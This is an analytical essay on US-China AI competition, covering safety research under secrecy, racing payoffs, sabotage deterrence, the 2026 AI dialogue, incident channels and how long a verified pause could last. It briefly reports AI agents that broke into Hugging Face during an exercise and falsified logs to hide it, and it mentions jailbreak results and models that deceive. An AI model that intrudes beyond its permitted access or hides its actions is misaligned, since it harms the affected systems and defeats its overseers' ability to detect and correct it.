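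Secrecy makes safety research less useful even if each country does as much of it as before. Imagine two programmes that each learn enough in six months to cut their later danger to 61 percent of what it would have been. If their findings differ and they share them, each cuts its danger to 0.61 × 0.61, or 37 percent. If they keep them secret, both stay at 61 percent. Sharing doesn't help if both have found the same things, but neither side can know that while the findings are secret.

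Safety research might suffer less than capability research, since a laboratory gives away less by publishing a way to test models than a way to make them stronger. Chinese laboratories could still be hurt badly, because they expect to rely on American alignment work. Some safety methods also reveal how a model works, so a laboratory that fears copying may keep those methods secret too.

Losing exchange between rivals also doesn't ease the pressure to win. Gan finds that if safety research became a quarter less productive, racing laboratories would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50 to 95 percent. They would have less reason to wait because waiting would protect them less. The chance of catastrophe would reach 89 percent.

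Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that much safety research consists of tests that reveal when a model has become too dangerous to develop further or release. These tests are of little use to a laboratory under too much competitive pressure to stop. A shortage of chips may give its engineers more time to find a fault, but the laboratory may still release the model if it fears that a rival is about to overtake it.

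An agreed slowdown could relieve that pressure, provided each side could check that the other was complying. A laboratory that found a fault could fix it without falling behind, and the parties could agree to move computing power from capability to safety research. But agreeing to slow down doesn't guarantee that shift. If the laboratories spent a year's pause serving customers, the result would be the 57 percent in the table instead of the 15 percent.

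### Is any delay welcome?

Someone who expects advanced AI to be very dangerous might welcome a slowdown whatever causes it. Rival governments may never agree to slow down, whereas a shortage of chips or foreign engineers delays research without anyone's consent. Some learning about safety would continue despite the shortage. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because laboratories also learn by studying models already in use.

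Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He sees more value in extra time now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, since researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but only if laboratories use it for alignment. Governments could use the time too, since laws and public debate move more slowly than software.

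One objection is that rivalry may not delay the most capable systems. Chip controls mostly slow China, and may speed up the leading American laboratories. Laboratories may also make up some of any delay later, because computing power continues to accumulate. Those held back by a lack of findings or engineers could advance much faster once they had them.

The hazard equation also leaves out war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophes that alignment research alone wouldn't prevent, including deliberate misuse of AI and a preventive attack by a country that fears losing the race. AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping countries find each other's missiles and submarines. A government that thought it might lose its weapons in a surprise attack would have less time to decide whether a warning was real. Hostility between the two countries makes these risks worse, even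 if it slows AI research.

A delay caused by conflict can still help if it comes early and safety research continues at nearly its usual rate. But a delay that leaves people no better prepared mainly prolongs the danger, and one caused by conflict may add the risk of war.

### A lead as a safety margin

Some people accept rivalry but want one country to be far enough ahead to slow down safely. Anthropic makes part of this case in *2028*, arguing that when Chinese models are close behind, companies feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments are reluctant to impose rules. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies time to set rules and make talks with Beijing about safety more likely to succeed.

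Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Using a common method of getting around safeguards, American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

A large lead could be very valuable if the leader used it to pause. In Gan's baseline, a two-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent, compared with 40 percent for a one-year pause. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American laboratories keep releasing much more capable models and extend their lead, with no slowdown. Amodei does propose slowing down, as long as the United States stays ahead.

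A leader also has to decide when to use its lead. Gan finds that using it early usually helps more than saving it for the most dangerous stage, because what people learn early protects every later model. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earliest knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year-long pause is about month 9. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning. Even in this case, the pause should begin well before the last three months, which contain three quarters of the danger. A government that waited for unmistakable signs of danger would probably start too late.

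In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down and still keep its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack expects computing power to increasingly substitute for additional researchers as AI takes over more research. The paper also considers what could go wrong, including a failure of export controls and a Chinese decision to pool computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

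ChinaTalk also finds that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than many people expect. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, Chinese laboratories would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not end it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful, arguing that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier and that a rival could steal a model outright. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. A company can't close that gap in a few months. ChinaTalk's reasoning applies to a follower that learns from released models, but a thief could take a model that the leader was holding back for safety.

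A country that leads in AI might not use its lead to work on safety. Many American politicians want the lead for other reasons. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in Global Times. Qian found that Washington lacked a clear idea of how large a lead is enough. Without one, a government can always decide that its lead is still too small to use for safety.

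The companies' record is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and its six-week training delay supports him. But he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke the promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that companies that think their models are dangerous are free to slow down on their own. A lead over China wouldn't make slowing down easy, because each company would still have American competitors.

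China is unlikely to accept a growing American lead without responding. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in Global Times say that both the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who want to keep going aim to contain China. Global Times is a Party newspaper, but Amodei does combine his call for slower development with one for tighter controls on chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components.

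Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that China might attack first, and adds that it could do so even if the United States were not about to gain permanent dominance. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. An American lead in AI could therefore frighten China but be too small to protect the United States from the consequences.

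The premise about technology looks the strongest of the three. With its computing power, the United States could probably keep some lead through a moderate slowdown, at least if laboratories could protect their models from theft. There is much less evidence that the government would choose to slow down once it had that lead, or that China would wait during the slowdown.

### The case against racing to AGI

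Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's interests, even if the country is likely to win. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0.

They then lower two of the payoffs. A mutual race falls from 2 to 1, because both countries would face a greater risk of catastrophe. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because AGI might not let the winner dominate the loser, especially if the loser were only slightly behind. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

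These payoffs support restraint less strongly than that conclusion implies. A country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse for a country that takes its rival's choice as given.

The argument is stronger if one country's choice affects the other's, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 20 percent chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average, and racing 1.4. If the rival had a 60 percent chance of holding back either way, racing would be worth 2.2, making it the better choice.

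One argument that a rival's choice is still open rests on observations from 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were free to download. American companies have since restricted access to their models, so some of this evidence is weaker now.

Defenders of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful models to study and, eventually, to help with the research. If so, slowing AI would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that when AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

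Another defence is that self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control, in which case neither country would have the advantage.

They take no position on the hardest case for them, a rival that will race whatever happens, because they think it's unrealistic to be certain of that. But Amodei worries that China might not slow down when the United States does, and that worry doesn't require certainty. A promise to slow down wouldn't resolve that worry unless each side could check what the other was doing.

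### Slowing a rival by sabotage

Rivals could also slow AI by attacking each other's projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments use the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

Under MAIM, a country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try, and all would have more time to prepare. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider these threats cheaper and more reliable than trying to win a race.

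Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but see a serious danger of escalation. Governments and companies would protect their most important projects more heavily, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs security flaws. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

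Misjudgement could also start a conflict. A government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a forbidden system in a data centre, especially if the rival had begun to hide its work. Deterrence also requires both governments to believe that crossing a line would provoke an attack. A leader who didn't take superintelligence seriously might cross it without realising that the other side was ready to fight over it.

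That line would be hard to draw and would keep moving. Better chips and more efficient training methods would gradually let countries build dangerous systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the delay would make AI safer. Researchers would have longer to solve alignment, but governments would also want AI that could spy on rivals and disable their projects. Training systems to seek power over an enemy could make them more likely to seek power over everyone else. They also cannot say whether deterrence is more likely to lead to nuclear war than the race it is meant to prevent.

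## What rivals can agree on while they compete

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty while each kept thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. Rivals can make a deal without trusting each other if both gain from it and each can tell whether the other is keeping it. Possible AI deals differ in how much access they require, from a warning about an accident, which takes one message, to a verified pause, which requires inspectors in the other country's data centres.

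| Agreement | What crosses the border | Speed | Shape | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Warnings, and accounts of how each side tests models | Almost no change | Little change | Better knowledge of accidents and safety practice |
| Joint safety research | Methods and some researchers | Little change, unless a safety method also improves models | Less duplicated safety work | Better knowledge of safety practice |
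| Technology in return for restraint | Many of the leader's findings | Slower in the riskiest work, perhaps faster elsewhere | The laggard moves to safer uses | The laggard learns a lot about the leader's capabilities |
| Verified pause | Inspectors, chip counts and research records | A much slower frontier | Effort moves from capability to safety and wide use | The largest gain, since each side sees the other's work |

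### The official talks

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They planned to meet again, but the two governments agreed on little before 2026 apart from the November 2024 pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

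In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

China's state broadcaster then published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for talks, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Under those terms, the talks should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first show that any rules bind American companies. The think tank considers the second condition mostly met, because American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier companies from 2028.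 But on 8 September Bessent ruled out the most ambitious topic, saying that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't.

The United States and China held the first round of their dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

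The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for September, and the governments achieved the easiest, a warning channel. They also set a date for more talks. In their published statements, they don't define what counts as a genuine security threat, promise to publish alignment research, or mention slowing AI development.

Bessent expected the two sides to use their November talks to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more specific Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. China wanted a shared scale for grading risks, a say for other countries, and rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

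Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 pledge, but no written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

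Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. In the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri was still discussing what the two sides should talk about next.

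### What a warning channel can do

Rivals need a channel for warning each other because AI can now cause an incident that looks like an attack. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA. If similar agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers with signs of a cover-up.

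In a phone call, the American company could say which accounts its agents had used and when it would shut them down, and Chinese engineers could check both claims against their own records. A quick warning would also help them limit the damage. The call would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker would also deny responsibility.

Paul Triolo tells VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the channel and a threshold for using it. Kyle Chan suggests a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The September agreement does not set one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a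 stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call.

Calls between rivals sometimes go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. Military contacts have improved since then. Officials from both countries met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. An agreement on preventing military accidents is still unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

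Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. This is a good argument against expecting a treaty, but a warning channel doesn't require either country to give up hope of winning. Even a government that expects to win doesn't want its rival to mistake an accident for an attack. McGuire himself thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

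A rival might also use talks to gain time. China could keep officials in Washington hopeful about an agreement while its laboratories caught up. This would work only if the United States delayed restrictions to keep the talks going, and so far it has not. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting American chips abroad.

Each government would also learn from honest incident reports how well the other side's laboratories monitor their agents, which it can't learn from satellites or public tests. A laboratory that notices a runaway agent within minutes has better monitoring than one that learns of it from the victim. But the reports would reveal weaknesses too, and Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

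### Safety research that gives little away

Joint research requires more exchange than a warning does, and it can help the rival in ways neither side intended. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks. Joint work on safety may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

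The risks of sharing research depend on the subject. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful, so sharing improvements to that method can strengthen a competitor's products. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.

Bucknall and colleagues find that two kinds of work, *verification* and shared protocols, look more suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification means ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement. Shared protocols are common procedures, such as those for testing a model or responding when it behaves dangerously. A procedure can specify who runs a test and when to stop training without revealing how the model works. By this reasoning, Bessent's planned exchange of testing practice is safest if each side describes its procedures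 but keeps its most sensitive test questions secret.

Stafford and colleagues found that sharing safety methods can tempt both sides to use a dangerous technology if the methods make it only modestly safer. Verification research also avoids this problem, because a better way to count a rival's chips doesn't make any model safer to release.

The United States and the Soviet Union did joint research on how to verify nuclear tests during the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test and Soviet scientists measured an American one. Each country learned how well the other's instruments worked, and two years later both ratified a treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

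The Center for American Progress goes further and proposes that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing in return, because safer Chinese models would be less dangerous to Americans. This argument is most convincing for methods that greatly reduce the danger, and the warning from Stafford and colleagues still applies to small improvements.

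### Why some safety technology is hard to share

Even a country that wants to make its rival safer may find it difficult. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of American help with nuclear safety and security, Jeffrey Ding argues that simple technology is easy to share because a short description may be enough, but complex technology depends on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which requires a long relationship and exposes more secrets.

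In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevented unauthorized detonation of its nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the first locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive details of the weapons. Later locks were more complex and closely tied to a weapon's design, and the United States did not share them with China in the 1990s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its arsenal, but not the locks.

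Russia received much more help after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories for years and worked together to improve how Russia guarded and counted its nuclear material. Russia was then much less of a rival, so the technology alone doesn't explain the difference.

A Chinese laboratory could use a written procedure for testing an AI model without help from the people who wrote it. Methods for keeping a frontier model under control are harder to share, because they involve many small judgements that engineers learn on the job, and explaining those judgements may reveal how the model works.

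If Ding is right, the harm from losing scientific exchange will come later. American and Chinese researchers still write papers together on AI safety, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field. But if fear of investigation ends these working relationships, the two governments may later agree to share a complex safety method and find that few people on either side know each other well enough to do it.

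### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also persuade a rival to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race, and it might do better to offer knowledge than money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stops competing for transformative AI. In the model, both states do research and can share some of the results. Progress depends partly on luck, and a new technology may harm both states. The first to develop transformative AI gains a great deal, and the other loses.

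Paying a laggard to stay out of the race works badly because the leader soon has no reason to keep paying. Suppose the leader would lose 20 if the laggard won, and the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning if it races. Keeping it out is worth 4 to the leader, so the leader would pay 1 a year. But the laggard falls further behind while it stays out. Once its chance of winning drops to 2 percent, keeping it out is worth only 0.4, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Paying everything at the start fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

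If the leader shares every discovery once it is six months old, the laggard never falls much more than six months behind. The laggard is then close enough to threaten to return to the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue.

The bargain also avoids duplicated work, so both states can learn as quickly as if each did its own research, but at lower cost. The leader has already tested what it shares, so the laggard doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. With less fear of losing, the leader may take longer to check a risky technology before using it.

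The bargain depends on the gap between the two states. When ordinary advances in AI are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, it works only within a certain range:

- If the gap is too small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.
- If the gap is too large, the leader has little to fear from the laggard and keeps its discoveries.

When ordinary advances are worth less, the leader can persuade a rival that is far behind to stay out of the race. McGuire's point about China is therefore more serious for such a deal than for a warning channel, because a country only months behind may want far more than the leader is willing to share.

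Neither side needs perfect information about the other to make a bargain. A leader could hide a discovery, but it would usually have to give up the profit from turning it into a product. Stafford and Trager find that some bargains still work when the leader can't always tell whether the laggard is cheating. Their main model assumes that both sides can measure how much knowledge has been shared, which would be difficult in practice, so they suggest handing over all research up to an agreed date.

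Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build a bomb have done so. US protection of its allies also explains some of this success, and civilian help can contribute to weapons programs. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though India never joined the treaty. Most countries that did join were also much further from a bomb than China is from the AI frontier.

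China already gets a lot of American knowledge without promising anything in return. An offer to share findings would be worth more if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, but then the US government would be giving away what it has just worked to protect. The government would also need the companies' consent, since they own the findings.

A narrower trade might be easier to agree on. The United States could offer models and technical help for medicine or manufacturing, and China could agree not to pursue AI systems that develop their own successors. That would suit the Chinese government if Chan is right that it cares more about putting AI to use than about AGI. It would also change the kind of AI China develops more than the overall pace of its progress.

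### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. They warned that this research could speed up development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

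The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and they did not say what pacing would involve. IFP examines their claims and finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but less evidence about how much this speeds up progress. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers the dangers harder to measure but serious enough to prepare for.

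IFP proposes a conditional rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move engineers and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to wider use. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still accept the rule, because it would take effect only if dangerous acceleration occurred.

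AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today, so pacing would change the shape of progress as well as its speed. The rule's benefit would depend heavily on how much of their effort companies moved into safety research, since a pause they spent serving customers would prevent much less danger.

Bessent rejects a pause because, he says, China won't pause. If the Chinese government reasons the same way, the two governments are in a trust dilemma, and neither will find out whether the other would have agreed. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese government has selfish reasons to listen. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Party leaders probably worry more about a rushed American model than about Chinese ones. Xi said in a recent speech that AI should always remain under human control.

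That doesn't show China would slow down, but the two governments could prepare before deciding whether to do so. IFP recommends that they use their dialogue to draft guidelines for managing a sudden acceleration and to work on ways to verify a later agreement. Neither country would have to slow down to do this. The same paper calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing would probably take as proof that the Americans mainly want to stay ahead.

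### Promises about how a lead will be used

A country might tolerate a rival's lead in AI if it didn't fear how the rival would use that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", though it doesn't require the United States to develop AI more slowly. It is meant to make a rival less likely to attack first.

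A promise reassures a rival only if a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to make it. Suppose an aggressive US government would lose 10 in reputation by breaking a public promise and gain 100 by using AI to dominate its rivals. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it, so a rival can't infer good intentions from the promise. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem, because a penalty that matters today may look trivial beside the power that AI could bring.

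The *type shift* problem is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might believe the current American president and still worry about the next one. They might also expect that any government would become more aggressive once it could get its way.

Patell and Guest think promises become more useful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 40 percent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 30 percent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 6 percent. If reassurance cuts the 30 percent to 15, the combined chance falls to 3 percent. If China would risk a war only when the danger was above 5 percent, this partial reassurance would be enough to keep it from doing so.

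One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how a model behaves. Stronger measures would make domination difficult or impossible, but some of them depend on technology that doesn't exist. Promises by the companies alone would probably not be enough, because rivals may see a company's AI as part of its country's power. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power, even though a private company had built it.

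### How long a pause could last

A joint pause would require rivals to share more information than any of the other agreements. The AI Futures Project has proposed one that would begin in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and last five years. The United States and China would declare all their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in the audited centres, and both sides would open their research to inspection.

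Each country would still be tempted to cheat on a pause, so the other must be able to detect a secret programme and respond before it is too late. Gan calculates how much time the other country would have. A pause can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from the agreement.

The time to respond shrinks during a pause because companies keep installing chips, which gives the follower much more computing power to put into a secret programme. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. By Gan's equations, it would need about one month after five years.

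A shorter response time requires more monitoring, and at some point the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits. The table shows when this happens in Gan's example.

| Conditions | How long both countries would gain from keeping the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never begins |

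The exact number of months depends on assumptions about how much each country values winning and avoiding disaster, which nobody has measured. The more reliable conclusion is that if computing power keeps growing, inspections that are good enough in the first year will not be good enough in the fifth. Limiting the number of new chips would keep inspections adequate for longer, but it would also leave less computing power for customers and safety research.

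A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Supporters of chip controls could therefore argue, though they seldom do, that controls could make a later pause easier to police. China could reply that the controls would also leave it permanently behind, so it would have little reason to sign a pause agreement.

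Gan counts the cost of inspectors and equipment but not the risk that inspections would reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this risk is why arms control is rare. Iraq's experience supports them, because American officials used information from United Nations weapons inspections there in the 1990s to help choose targets for air strikes. If the Chinese government let foreigners map its data centres, it would have to consider that they could use the map in the same way.

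Better technology might let inspectors learn less and still detect cheating. They need to know whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, but not what its customers are doing or how its other models work. IFP wants the American government and industry to test equipment for this purpose and to build a demonstration data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without the other country's help, so that an agreement would depend less on inspectors. If such methods halved the cost of monitoring, the pause in Gan's example could last almost 13 months longer, but would still end well short of five years.
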